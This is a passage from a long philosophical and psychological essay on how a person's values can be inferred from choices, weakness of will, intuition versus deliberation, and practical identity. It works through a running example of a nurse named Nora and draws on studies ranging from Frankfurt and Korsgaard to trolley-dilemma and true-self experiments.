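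A person can say yes to each tweet and still have a different long-run preference about the evening. Nora might sincerely want more clips like every one she has seen and still wish she had stopped after five. Questions about single items cannot detect this conflict, which is the one Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

Milli and colleagues also ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's own answers and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. There may have been little civil disagreement to choose from among so few tweets. But Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may also be partly deliberate. If so, a platform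 that followed the planner's preferences would still show users attacks on their opponents.

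## Weakness of will: whether acting against one's judgment shows what one values

At midnight, Nora thinks it would be better to sleep than to watch another clip, but she taps on the next one anyway. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or *akrasia*, which means acting intentionally against one's own judgment of what is best. Present bias may explain why she finds the clip more tempting at midnight than at lunch, but it doesn't settle whether her action or her judgment is the better guide to what she values.

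### Three premises that conflict

Each of these statements is plausible:

1. When people are free to do either of two things, and intentionally do one of them, they do the one they want more.
2. People want more whichever of the two they judge better.
3. People sometimes freely and intentionally do what they judge worse.

Together, statements 1 and 2 imply that statement 3 is false. Socrates accepts this in Plato's *Protagoras*, where he claims that nobody who knows or believes that a better course is open to him will continue with a worse one. On his view, apparent weakness is a mistake about what is good, so Nora must believe, as she taps, that the clip is the better choice.

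Aristotle thought this clashed with what anyone can observe. He accepted that people give in against their better judgment, but held that someone who gives in has the knowledge without using it, much as a drunk can recite a philosopher's verses without taking them in. Nora might mumble "I should be asleep" in the same way.

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare defended Socrates' conclusion with an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out. The function of a value judgment is to guide conduct, and it can do so only if it implies an answer to the question "What shall I do?" That answer has to be a command to oneself, and anyone who sincerely accepts such a command and is able to obey it does obey it. So a person who could do what he calls best, but doesn't, never sincerely judged it best. According to Hare, someone who seems to act against his judgment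 either has an irresistible desire that makes him unable to follow it, or is using "I ought to" only to report what other people think.

These explanations don't seem to cover every case. J. L. Austin described taking two segments of an ice-cream dessert that had one segment for each diner. He didn't snatch them or lose control. He wrote that people often succumb to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

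In a 1970 paper, Donald Davidson tried to keep all three statements by reading the third more narrowly. The detective Hercule Poirot can think that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard is guilty. Similarly, Nora can judge that sleep is better given everything she has considered, without concluding outright that it is. Davidson held that only the outright conclusion has to match what she wants most. She doesn't contradict herself, but she is irrational because she fails to do what she judges better in light of all her reasons.

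Michael Bratman replied by imagining Sam, a depressed man who has drunk much of a bottle of wine the night before an early start. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam answers that he doesn't. Unlike Poirot, he has reached his conclusion: he thinks it would be best to stop, but he is drinking anyway.

Watson in effect rejects statement 2 by distinguishing wanting from valuing, since a person may want something more than he thinks it deserves. In a later paper he also doubted that people who give in do so freely. If Nora judged sleep better and could have resisted the clip, he would ask why she didn't. For this reason another encyclopedia article, *Weakness of the Will*, lists him with Socrates and Hare among those who think strictly akratic action is impossible.

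Alfred Mele also rejects statement 2, but allows that the person may be free. He points out that a reward close at hand can move people more than they think it is worth. Hare had warned that if judging something best had no special link to action, choosing the worse option would be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest in sight and picking up another. But people could usually, rather than always, do what they judge best. Sam would then be puzzling but still possible, and Nora's tap would be some evidence, but not proof, that she thinks the clip better.

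### Broken resolutions

Nora's tap also breaks a resolution, since she decided on Sunday to close the app at eleven. In 1999 Richard Holton argued that weakness of will is giving up resolutions too readily, not acting against one's judgment. He defines a resolution as an intention a person forms to resist inclinations she expects to feel later. She is weak-willed if she unreasonably abandons it because of those inclinations. A runner who misses Tuesday's run because she broke her leg is not weak-willed.

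A smoker who thinks it best to quit, but never resolves to, acts against her judgment without breaking a resolution. If Nora persuades herself at midnight that the clips are worth the lost sleep, she breaks her resolution but does what she thinks best at the time. Alison McIntyre argued that such rationalizing is usually worse than giving in with a clear head. Rationalizing also makes a person's values harder to discover, because the person no longer holds a judgment that conflicts with the act.

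A person can break a resolution without acting against any ranking of their options. According to a review of his 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Holton thinks people often decide without judging either option better, because they are indifferent, find the options incommensurable or have no time to work it out. Someone who chose nursing over teaching in this way, resolved to stick with it and quit in the first hard month could be weak-willed without having valued nursing more.

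Holton also claimed that his account captures what people ordinarily mean by "weakness of will". When Mele asked students to define the phrase, about 15 per cent mentioned doing something one believes one shouldn't, and only about 1 per cent doing something one had decided not to. May and Holton (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, used short stories instead, because people tend to be better at applying a concept than at defining it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a character had displayed weakness of will.

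The first experiment, with 97 people, used a different character for each combination. Newman, a dieter, eats doughnuts against his judgment and his resolution. Christabel, a Victorian wife, thinks an affair would be wrong and disastrous but plans one and goes through with it. Rocky thinks he shouldn't play football, because he promised his mother he wouldn't, but decides to play and then stays away out of fear. Kima has an affair without any qualms. The second experiment, with 274 students, used four versions of a story about Carl, who longs to go skydiving against his doctor's advice.

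| What the character acted against | Average rating, first experiment | Average rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment and resolution | 5.57 | 4.01 |
| Judgment only | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| Resolution only | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| Neither | 3.08 | 2.00 |

Acting against a judgment and breaking a resolution each raised the ratings, but neither alone was enough for clear agreement. May and Holton conclude that the ordinary concept of weakness of will has typical features rather than a strict definition. Christabel may even have shown strength of will in carrying out her plan, a possibility Yao explores in *Strong-willed Akrasia* (2017).

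In a third experiment, Phil resolves to stay at home and read, thinks that would be best, but goes out with his friends. The 117 participants agreed about half a point more strongly that he was weak-willed when the friends were going to pick fights with immigrant children than when they were going to watch a movie. May and Holton suggest that Carl's ratings were low because skydiving is morally neutral. But watching a movie is also neutral, and Phil's rating was 5.23 when he skipped reading French literature to do it. Carl's ratings may instead have been low because participants found it odd to call someone weak for jumping out of a plane.

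### What a choice reveals

Economists often treat a person's choices as revealing what the person prefers. The same reasoning, applied to values, would conclude that Nora values the clips more than her sleep. She gives up nothing by saying over lunch that she values her sleep, but she gave up most of an hour of it to watch the clips, even though she knew she could have gone to sleep. Hare similarly held that the surest way to learn a person's moral principles is to study what the person does when faced with a choice.

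The argument works well against a man who tells his friends every January that he values learning Welsh and has never opened the textbook. But it depends on the disputed premise that people want most what they judge best, because a choice by itself shows only what moved the person. It also gives conflicting results when applied to all of Nora's choices. If she pays on Sunday for software that locks the app at eleven, that is also a costly choice, and it reveals the opposite preference. To decide which choice expresses her values, an observer needs a reason to treat one motive as more her own.

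Frankfurt proposed such a reason in 1971. His unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to abstain. He wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him, which is a second-order desire, a desire about his own desires. By having this second-order desire, he *identifies* with the desire to abstain and makes it his own, while the craving moves him like an outside force. When he takes the drug, he acts against what he values.

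Watson objected that a second-order desire is only another desire. The addict might regard it as foreign too, perhaps as a leftover from a strict childhood, and would then need a third-order desire to endorse it, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the regress by committing himself decisively. He later compared this to checking a sum, which people stop doing once they are confident that further checks would give the same answer. Eventually he held that the person need only be satisfied with the desire, meaning that he has no inclination to change it. But people can lack that inclination because they are exhausted or depressed.

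Watson's own solution was to give a person's *valuational system*, their judgments about what is worth doing, authority over their *motivational system*, which is whatever moves them to act. He thought this avoided the regress because someone who judges that sleep is better already sides with sleep. He later conceded that people can wholeheartedly do something because it is fun or thrilling, even though they don't judge it best, and seem entirely themselves while doing it.

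Bratman relies on *self-governing policies*, which are plans about which desires to count as reasons. Nora might have a policy that her wish for another clip counts for nothing after eleven. On Bratman's view, the policy's authority comes from the way it connects her decisions over the years, so it needs no endorsement from a higher level. But a policy can keep someone in a life she has stopped caring about. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly described Emily, a doctoral student in chemistry who has always thought it best to finish her degree. Each time she reconsiders, she discounts her growing sadness and restlessness. If she walks out on impulse one day, leaving may fit more of her beliefs and desires than her judgment that she should finish.

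### Huckleberry Finn and the unwilling addict

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that Jim is Miss Watson's property and that helping him escape is a kind of theft. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he says white. Afterwards he blames himself for being too weak to do what was right.

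Jonathan Bennett used the scene in 1974 to argue that a person's sympathies can be better than his principles and should sometimes correct them. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued in a 1999 paper that a belief or desire belongs more fully to a person the more deeply it is rooted and the better it fits with the rest of what the person believes and wants. Huck's loyalty to Jim grew out of long days of shared food, talk and danger. He learned his belief about Miss Watson's property from his town, and it conflicts with how he treats Jim. On their view, the lie expresses what Huck cares about better than his judgment does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Arpaly's remark that a best judgment "is just another belief".

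Defenders of the traditional view reply that someone who acts against his own conclusion has reasoned badly, even if the result is good. They may be right about Huck's rationality, but people can express what they care about while reasoning badly.

Watson might answer instead that Huck never valued returning Jim, just as the man brought up to think divorce wicked may see no reason of his own to stay married. In that case, the lie wouldn't conflict with Huck's values. But Watson identifies a person's values by what they would say in a cool and honest moment, and Huck would probably say then that he ought to give Jim up.

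Some lapses differ from Huck's. The unwilling addict also acts against his judgment, but his craving fits with little else he cares about, and he would be delighted to lose it. Huck could lose his reluctance to turn Jim in only by ceasing to care about him. Huck's loyalty would also probably weaken if he learned that Jim meant to rob him, whereas an addict's craving can persist after he has stopped enjoying the drug. As Watson observed, someone acting under compulsion may be trying only to get rid of a desire, not to satisfy it.

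Edmund Henden adds that many addicts put as much effort into abstaining as would be enough for most tasks. That effort is evidence of what they value. Huck makes no comparable effort to turn Jim in and gives up at the first question. Nora falls in between. Watching videos after a long shift meets a need for rest that she does care about, but by the fortieth minute she is no longer resting.

### Observers and the "true self"

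Readers who side with Huck's act and with the addict's judgment may do so only because they approve of friendship and disapprove of drugs. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is no part of her true self. In a second version, heroin repels her, and she wishes it didn't because her friends all use it. She rejects her aversion just as she rejected the craving, but people tend to count the aversion as part of her true self.

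Knobe considers heroin a bad test of Frankfurt's theory because people already think that taking it is bad. He therefore adds a neutral case, in which Sandra keeps staying up to read about one university subject while judging that she ought to study another. He reports that most people attribute Sandra's unreflective urge to her true self, though he gives no figures.

In a related study published in 2014, Newman, Bloom and Knobe described people whose behaviour had changed and asked participants whether the change came from the true self or from a more superficial part. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman summarize the results in *The True Self*. When a neglectful father became loving, participants attributed the change to his true self, but when a loving father became neglectful, they attributed it to the superficial part. Liberals thought that a person's homosexual desires belonged to the true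 self, and conservatives thought they did not.

Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the experiments with 803 Americans and found the same pattern. Leaving other factors aside, whether a change was morally good accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in participants' choices between true self and surface self, compared with 39 per cent originally. The effect of participants' politics was 35 per cent, up from 4, but the two figures are hard to compare because Lee and Feldman changed the rating scale and offered more political labels. Chambers (2025), in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, considers the study a successful replication.

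In five experiments, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014, *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*) found that people tend to think everyone has a true self that calls them to be good, and that this belief affects their judgments about what someone values and whether someone is weak-willed. If Nora's sister and her ward manager disagree about whether the real Nora is the one who stays late, each may be reporting what she herself approves of.

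Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self is a fiction, because its content depends on the observer's values and people keep believing in it whatever the evidence. The experiments do not establish this, since they studied observers and cannot rule out that something in Huck makes his loyalty more his own than his judgment. But they do show that the feeling of recognizing someone's real self is very poor evidence, and Frankfurt's addict and Bennett's Huck are both persuasive partly because of that feeling.

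Arpaly and Schroeder's standard is less vulnerable, because an observer can apply it even to desires he dislikes. Suppose a man sincerely judges all races equal, but his jokes, habits and friendships have long shown racial contempt. If he snubs a neighbour against his own judgment, the snub may express what he cares about, even if he would like to say that it wasn't really him. People sometimes accept verdicts like this. In one of the 2014 experiments, many participants assigned both attitudes to the true self of a man who approved of same-sex couples on principle but felt repelled by them.

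### Lapses and regret as evidence

A single lapse shows which desire was stronger at that moment, but it is weak evidence of a person's values, because even people who value sleep more than videos sometimes stay up watching them. Suppose Nora says she values sleep more. If people who do value it more stay up on 40 per cent of nights, and people who only claim to value it more stay up on 80 per cent, one late night doubles the odds that her claim is false. Five late nights in a row multiply the odds by 32 if each night is independent of the others.

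But some people may value sleep more and still stay up on 80 per cent of nights, because they find the app hard to resist. The number of late nights could not distinguish them from people who only claim to value sleep, but what they do around the lapses might. If Nora moves her charger to the kitchen, and feels relieved when the internet fails at eleven, she probably does value sleep more. If she never tries to prevent the next late night, and goes looking for a signal when the connection drops, her Sunday remarks may describe a value she only thinks she ought to have. A pattern of behaviour can also reveal a value the person has never acknowledged, as it would if Huck kept finding reasons not to report Jim.

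Regret is evidence of how a person sees a choice afterwards, when her view may have changed. She might also have regretted the alternative. Huck feels low after his lie but decides that he would have felt just as bad if he had handed Jim over, so his regret cannot show which he valued more. If Nora has never woken up sorry that she went to bed at eleven, her regret about the videos is better evidence of what she values than Huck's regret is of what he values.

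## Intuition and deliberation: which judgments express a person's values

Suppose Nora spent two evenings filling in her living will, with a leaflet and a list of arguments on each side. Last Sunday at dinner, she remarked offhand that she would put up with nearly anything to see the children grown. Some people would trust the living will more because she thought harder about it. Others would say that the remark shows what she really feels, and that she talked herself into the answers on the form. Both groups assume that people judge in two different ways and that one of these ways comes closer to what a person values.

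### Two kinds of thinking

Psychologists call theories of this sort dual-process theories. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman described a System 1 that works quickly and automatically, with little effort, and a System 2 that handles tasks that need attention, such as long multiplication. The psychologist Keith Stanovich had introduced those labels in 1999. He later dropped them because they suggest exactly two systems in the brain, and now refers to Type 1 and Type 2 processes.

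*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defines Type 2 processes as those that require working memory, which holds the few things a person is thinking about at the moment, and allow hypothetical thinking, in which a person imagines a situation while keeping it separate from the real one. Type 1 processes don't require working memory and run automatically once triggered. They are also often fast, unconscious and prone to bias, but those features are not part of the definition. On this view, which Kahneman shared, Type 1 processes supply a default answer that Type 2 processes may or may not change.

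A well-known puzzle illustrates the idea. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. It actually costs 5 cents, because if it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

Evans and Stanovich also cite experiments in which people judged logical arguments. People accepted 71 per cent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56 per cent of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. When they had to hurry, they reasoned less logically and relied more on whether the conclusion was believable. This suggests that they were not simply guessing, because guessing should have made both logic and believability matter less.

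Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, object that nobody has shown that the supposed features of each type of process occur together. Theorists often assume that a process is either intentional, controllable, conscious and effortful, or none of these. The answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball puzzle is intentional, because it comes only to people who are trying to solve the puzzle, but also uncontrollable, because it comes to mind whether they like it or not.

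Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues replied in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018) that a dual-process theory needs only one defining feature. Melnikoff and Bargh answered in *The Insidious Number Two* that a feature unconnected to any other would predict nothing, and they quoted passages in which their critics still describe one type as fast and the other as slow. The dispute matters for values because people who call a judgment intuitive often infer that it is also thoughtless or outside the person's control. Sherman and Klein (2023) argue that researchers have to test which features a process has, and the same caution applies to Nora's remark.

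De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, gives up the assumption that some answers are available only through deliberation. If they were, a person could notice that her quick answer conflicted with the deliberate one only by deliberating first, so nothing could prompt her to start. He proposes instead that intuition can supply several answers, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and that the person's uncertainty depends on how close the strengths are:

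U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Here I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of two competing intuitions. If they are 0.9 and 0.2, U is 0.3, and if they are 0.6 and 0.5, U is 0.9. Someone who starts deliberating when U rises above 0.7 will deliberate only in the second case. Deliberation changes the strengths and stops when U falls below the threshold. It may involve working out a new answer, suppressing an intuition or looking for an argument for an answer the person already has.

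If De Neys is right, people deliberate mainly when their intuitions are nearly tied. Answers in such close cases are unstable anyway, so deliberate answers may look less stable than quick ones even if deliberating doesn't make them less stable. In the kidney studies, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer, which fits this explanation.

### The footbridge and the switch

Moral dilemmas have been the main test of whether intuition and deliberation favour different values. In the switch case, a runaway train will kill five workers unless someone pulls a lever to send it down a siding, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a very large man off a bridge into the train's path. People endorse pulling the lever more often than pushing the man, although either act kills one person and saves five.

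The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene explained the difference with a dual-process theory. He proposed that the thought of pushing someone to their death sets off a strong emotional reaction, which a person has to override by reasoning about harms and benefits in order to approve of the push. He called approval *utilitarian*, because it rests on the act's consequences, and refusal *deontological*, because it rests on the idea that some acts are wrong whatever good they do.

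In 2001, Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered such dilemmas. Cases like the footbridge produced more activity in regions that researchers then associated with emotion, and cases like the switch produced more in regions associated with working memory. People were also slow to approve of harming someone in cases like the footbridge. In 2004, Greene's group studied harder dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby to save hidden townspeople. When people approved, they showed more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex that the researchers linked to abstract reasoning and control.

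In a 2008 experiment, 82 students judged moral dilemmas while watching for a digit in a moving stream of numbers. This load slowed only the utilitarian answers, by about three-quarters of a second. It did not make those answers rarer, though one might expect it to if people needed free attention to reach them.

Only some of the early evidence has held up. McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the response times from 2001 and found that approvals were slower than refusals only when the analysis included a few scenarios, such as killing an unpleasant boss, that nearly everyone rejected quickly. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that the 2001 scans compared kinds of dilemma, so they could not show that approval and refusal come from different processes. In the 2004 study, a region that the researchers had linked to emotion was more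 active when people gave utilitarian answers.

Quinlan and Cohen also question the practice of inferring people's reasoning from their answers. This works only if people reason in one of these two ways, each way always leads to the same answer, and nobody makes mistakes. If half of a group say they would pull the lever, half the group might be utilitarians, or everyone might be answering at random.

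Some of the best evidence for Greene's theory comes from six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotion. They approved of harms like pushing the man more often than other people did. Critics took this as a problem for the theory, because they thought the damage included an area that utilitarian judgment requires on Greene's account. Greene replied that the patients lacked the emotional reaction and so had nothing to override. The result is good evidence that emotion contributes to refusal, but weaker evidence that approval comes from careful reasoning, since a person who feels little horror at pushing someone may approve without thinking much.

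### What a "utilitarian" answer measures

The philosopher Guy Kahane argued that approval of sacrificing one person in these dilemmas often reflects a weak aversion to harming people more than a strong concern for the greater good. In four studies he and his colleagues published in 2015, people who approved of such sacrifices did not show more concern for distant people in need. In one study they gave less to charity, and in another they were more tolerant of clear wrongdoing in business. The answer "push" alone does not show whether someone is concerned for the five lives or indifferent to the one.

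Utilitarian answers can also be intuitive. For example, most people readily agree that it is right to lie to save lives. An imaging study, *Cold or calculating?*, used eight dilemmas in which the deontological answer was more intuitive and ten in which the utilitarian answer was. An answer counted as intuitive if at least 12 of 18 independent judges gave it without reflection. The researchers linked counterintuitive utilitarian judgments to reduced activity in an area of the cingulate cortex, which they interpreted as a weaker aversion to harming. They scanned only 16 people, so the result needs support from larger studies.

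Other research favours Greene's account. In eight studies, Patil and colleagues (2021) found that people who reasoned better, or had a more deliberative style of thinking, favoured utilitarian solutions more but were no less concerned about causing harm. But *Intelligence is unrelated to consequentialist moral judgment in sacrificial moral dilemmas* combined three studies of 675 people in total and found almost no correlation (−.02) between intelligence and utilitarian answers. Perhaps a person's willingness to reflect matters more than intelligence, or perhaps the results differ because the studies measured moral judgment differently.

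Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The intuitive greater good*, tested more directly whether people reach utilitarian answers by correcting an intuition. Participants first answered a moral dilemma within a short deadline while remembering a complex visual pattern, which left them little opportunity to deliberate. They then saw the dilemma again and could take as long as they liked. In the vast majority of cases, participants whose final answer was utilitarian had already given that answer under the deadline, rather than correcting a different first answer.

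Some participants may have repeated their first answer to be consistent, but that would not explain why the first answer was already utilitarian. De Neys concedes that nobody can be sure the deadline prevented all deliberation. Still, this experiment combined deadlines and memory tasks, which earlier researchers had used separately to argue for the dual-process view.

Thinking for longer does not reliably move people towards utilitarian answers either. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög and colleagues (2016) report experiments with more than 1,400 people in which neither time pressure nor a memory task affected moral judgments. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) gave 119 Japanese students the switch case. The share of utilitarian answers was 52.9 per cent when students answered intuitively, 43.7 per cent when they deliberated and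 37.0 per cent after a group discussion. Students may have felt pressure to agree during the discussion, but that would not explain the earlier drop.

Greene has since accepted that neither answer is reliably faster. He still thinks one is more emotional and the other more rational, and he now relies partly on a theory about how people learn what to value.

### Cached and computed values

Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett, both psychologists, proposed in 2013 that people evaluate actions in two ways, which they borrowed from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward. A *cached* value belongs to an action itself and sums up how well that action has turned out before. A *computed* value comes from working out what the action is likely to cause and how good each outcome would be:

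New cached value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Computed value = Σ P(outcome) × value of outcome

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly a cached value changes, and P is the probability of each outcome if the person takes the action.

Suppose the evening shift on Nora's ward was understaffed for years, and staying late usually helped a patient. Staying has a cached value of 8 for her, and going home has one of 5. Then the ward hires another evening nurse. Staying now has only a 20 per cent chance of helping anyone, which would be worth 10 to her, so its computed value is 2. Going home gives her a 90 per cent chance of eating with the children, which would be worth 6, so its computed value is 5.4. Nora would stay if she relied on the cached values, but go home if she relied on the computed ones.

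If she follows the habit and each late evening brings the average reward of 2, then with α at 0.1 the cached value of staying falls to 7.4 after one evening and below 5 after seven. The computed value changes as soon as she hears about the new nurse.

Cushman uses this division to explain the footbridge case. Most people have learned from childhood that shoving others leads to trouble, so pushing has a negative cached value, while pulling a lever does not. In an experiment he and colleagues published in 2012, people pretended to hurt someone, for instance by firing a disabled gun at the experimenter. They knew the act was harmless, but their bodies showed more stress than when they watched someone else do it. An aversion to the act itself would explain this better than a prediction of harm. But few people have pushed anyone off a bridge, so the explanation also needs an account of how a cached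 value spreads from playground shoves to killing. Crockett adds a third influence, an inborn tendency to hold back when an action might lead to something bad.

The division improves on the distinction between fast and slow thinking because it specifies what information each kind of judgment uses. But it does not separate emotional judgments from unemotional ones, since a person must assign values to outcomes before computing with them. Nora can calculate her chances of eating with the children, but the calculation does not explain why a dinner with them is worth 6.

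### Reasons to trust each

The best argument for trusting deliberation is that it can use information intuition lacks and correct known mistakes. In one problem, people win a prize if they draw a red marble from either a tray with 1 red marble out of 10 or one with 9 out of 100. Many people pick the large tray because it holds more red marbles, though it gives them a 9 per cent chance instead of 10. Anyone who values the prize should be glad to have this mistake corrected. According to De Neys, a large study of such problems found that limiting deliberation cut accuracy modestly, from 62 to 52 per cent.

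Evans and Stanovich add that intuition does badly in "hostile" environments, where other people, such as advertisers, have learned which cues trigger it and arrange them for their own benefit. A plausible example is a video app that starts the next clip before Nora has decided to watch it.

Deliberation can also introduce errors. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, describes a study in which people judged whether sums such as (32 − 8)/4 leave a remainder. On problems where a shortcut worked, such as noticing that all the numbers are even, people with lower cognitive capacity did better. People with higher capacity more often worked through the steps, where they could make mistakes.

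Jonathan Haidt raised a different doubt in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), arguing that people usually reach moral judgments by intuition and then reason like a lawyer defending a client. In his best-known example, an adult brother and sister have sex once, in secret, with contraception, and come to no harm. Many people call this wrong, give reasons that the story rules out, and keep their verdict even after they run out of reasons. If Nora wrote her list of arguments in the same way, it may show only what she had already decided.

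Haidt's argument weakens the case for deliberation but doesn't show that intuitions deserve trust. The philosopher Peter Railton tried to show that they do in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014). He argued that feelings belong to a flexible learning system that tracks risks and benefits, often better than people can explain. He imagined a brother and sister who play Russian roulette, survive and feel closer afterwards. Most people would still rightly think the pair had acted badly, because of the risk they took. People may object to the incest in Haidt's story for a similar reason, even if they can't put it into words. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found that many participants did not believe Haidt's assurance that no harm would follow.

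In Railton's view, an intuition is only as reliable as the experience behind it. Nora has spent years at bedsides, so her sense that a patient is about to get worse deserves attention even when she can't justify it. But she has no such experience to inform her sense of what it would be like to need a ventilator herself.

### The jams and the posters

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested how looking for reasons affects people's preferences. They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts at a consumer magazine had ranked from very good to poor. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The ratings of students who gave no reasons correlated with the experts' ranking at .55 on average, compared with .11 for those who gave reasons.

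Wilson and Schooler concluded that looking for reasons had made the students' preferences worse. But a student can disagree with experts about jam without being mistaken about what she likes. The experiment shows that giving reasons changed the students' ratings, but showing that the new ratings were less their own would require a standard other than agreement with experts.

A later experiment, reported in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), used the participants' own satisfaction as the standard. The researchers let 43 women choose a poster to take home, either one showing a well-known painting or a humorous one. Of the women who first wrote down reasons for liking or disliking the posters, 36 per cent chose a humorous one, compared with 5 per cent of the women who did not. When the researchers telephoned three weeks later,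 the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choices.

The researchers' explanation is that people notice reasons that are easy to put into words. It is easier to say why a picture of a cat is funny than why a painting is beautiful, so a woman may talk herself into preferring the cat. A few weeks later, she may find that her old preference has returned, much as preferences did in the experiments by Simon and colleagues.

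The groups were small. About eight women chose a humorous poster in one group, and one woman did in the other. People also tire of jokes faster than of paintings, so some women may have truly preferred the cat on the day and tired of it later. And writing down reasons is only one way to deliberate. Had the women instead imagined each poster above their desks for a year, they might have favoured the painting.

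Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on the task. *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000) found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how well liked an advertisement would be but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon. Dijksterhuis and van Olden (2006) adapted the poster experiment and reported that people who did a distracting task before choosing were happier with their posters weeks later than people who had deliberated. But in a test of 399 people, Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) found no support for the broader claim that distraction improves complicated choices. The evidence supports a limited warning about deliberating over preferences that people find hard to explain, but not a general rule against thinking before choosing.

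### From a process to a person

De Neys warns against a tempting argument about morality: deliberation gives correct answers, utilitarian judgments come from deliberation, and so utilitarian judgments are correct. He rejects both premises. People can make the same kind of mistake about a person's values:

1. Deliberate judgments express a person's values.
2. Nora reached her refusal of a ventilator by deliberation.
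3. So her refusal expresses her values.

An experiment could support the second premise but could not establish the first. Watson's definition, which appeals to a cool moment, comes close to assuming the first premise. Readers who think that Huckleberry Finn's loyalty to Jim expresses his values better than his principles do will reject that premise. They and its defenders could agree on every fact about how Huck's mind works and still disagree about what makes an attitude a person's own.

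Evans and Stanovich similarly write that a person can be rational or irrational, but a process inside the person, such as recognizing faces, can only be efficient or inefficient. Saying that a process holds values is as odd as calling it rational. Nora holds the values, and she uses both intuition and deliberation for many different ends. She can deliberate about how to hide an hour of videos from her sister, for instance, so deliberation is not the same as the planner.

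Knowing how she reached a judgment can still help, because it shows what information she based it on. If her remark over lunch drew on years of watching patients build good lives with daily care, it may reflect more of what matters to her than the form does, even though it took her two seconds. If the remark came from a film she had seen the night before, and she filled out the form after talking to several people who had lived on ventilators, the form is probably the better guide. Her doctors would have to ask what she based each answer on, because the time she spent on it would tell them very little.

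## Practical identity: values that change with role and company

Nora is a nurse and a mother. On the way home from the ward, she changes her mind about whether she should have left at six, although she has learned nothing new. The main difference is that she judges first as a nurse and then as a mother.

### Reasons that come with an identity

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls being a nurse or a mother a *practical identity*, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living and her actions worth doing. Most people have a jumble of them, such as friend, believer and citizen. Each identity gives a person reasons that others lack. A nurse, for example, has a reason to check a patient's drip that a visitor does not. The identities that matter most to a person also create obligations, which people express when they say they couldn't live with themselves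 if they did a certain thing.

Some self-descriptions guide how people act without being practical identities. In *The Self as Narrator* and related essays, the philosopher David Velleman discusses the psychologist Prescott Lecky, who thought that some bright pupils keep misspelling words because they see themselves as poor spellers. Such a pupil acts in line with his view of himself, but he presumably doesn't value himself for being a poor speller.

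People can shed many of their identities. A man whose family treated him badly may stop seeing being a brother as a reason to do anything. Korsgaard thinks a person always has this choice, as long as she keeps at least one identity to act from. In *Choice and Practical Identity in Korsgaard's Ethics*, Carlsmith finds it implausible that identities are this voluntary. For example, Nora could resign from her job and still catch herself noticing strangers' swollen ankles.

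Roles also come with aims that their holders did not choose. Aristotle observed that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to cure. The French philosopher Vincent Descombes applies this idea to a Nazi who is also rector of a university and uses both positions to serve the party. Descombes thinks this is a mistake, because a rector's aim is to promote learning. The man might know this and care more about the party, so the argument might not change his mind. But the case shows that holding to one aim in every role can be a fault.

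### From being a nurse to valuing humanity

Being a nurse gives Nora a reason to relieve pain, but it doesn't give her a reason to be a nurse. Korsgaard argues that anyone who asks for such a reason will end up having to value her own humanity, meaning her capacity to choose her aims by reasoning. Brown, in *Kantian Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Identities*, reconstructs the argument like this:

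1. To value anything rationally, a person must have reasons to value it.
2. To have those reasons, she must value a practical identity that they come from.
3. To value a practical identity rationally, she must have reasons to value it.
4. To have those reasons, she must value her identity as a rational human being.
5. So to value anything rationally, she must value her own humanity.

Brown finds the first premise hard to deny, but Frankfurt thought that love is an exception. In his view, a father needs no reason to love his child, and that love gives him reasons.

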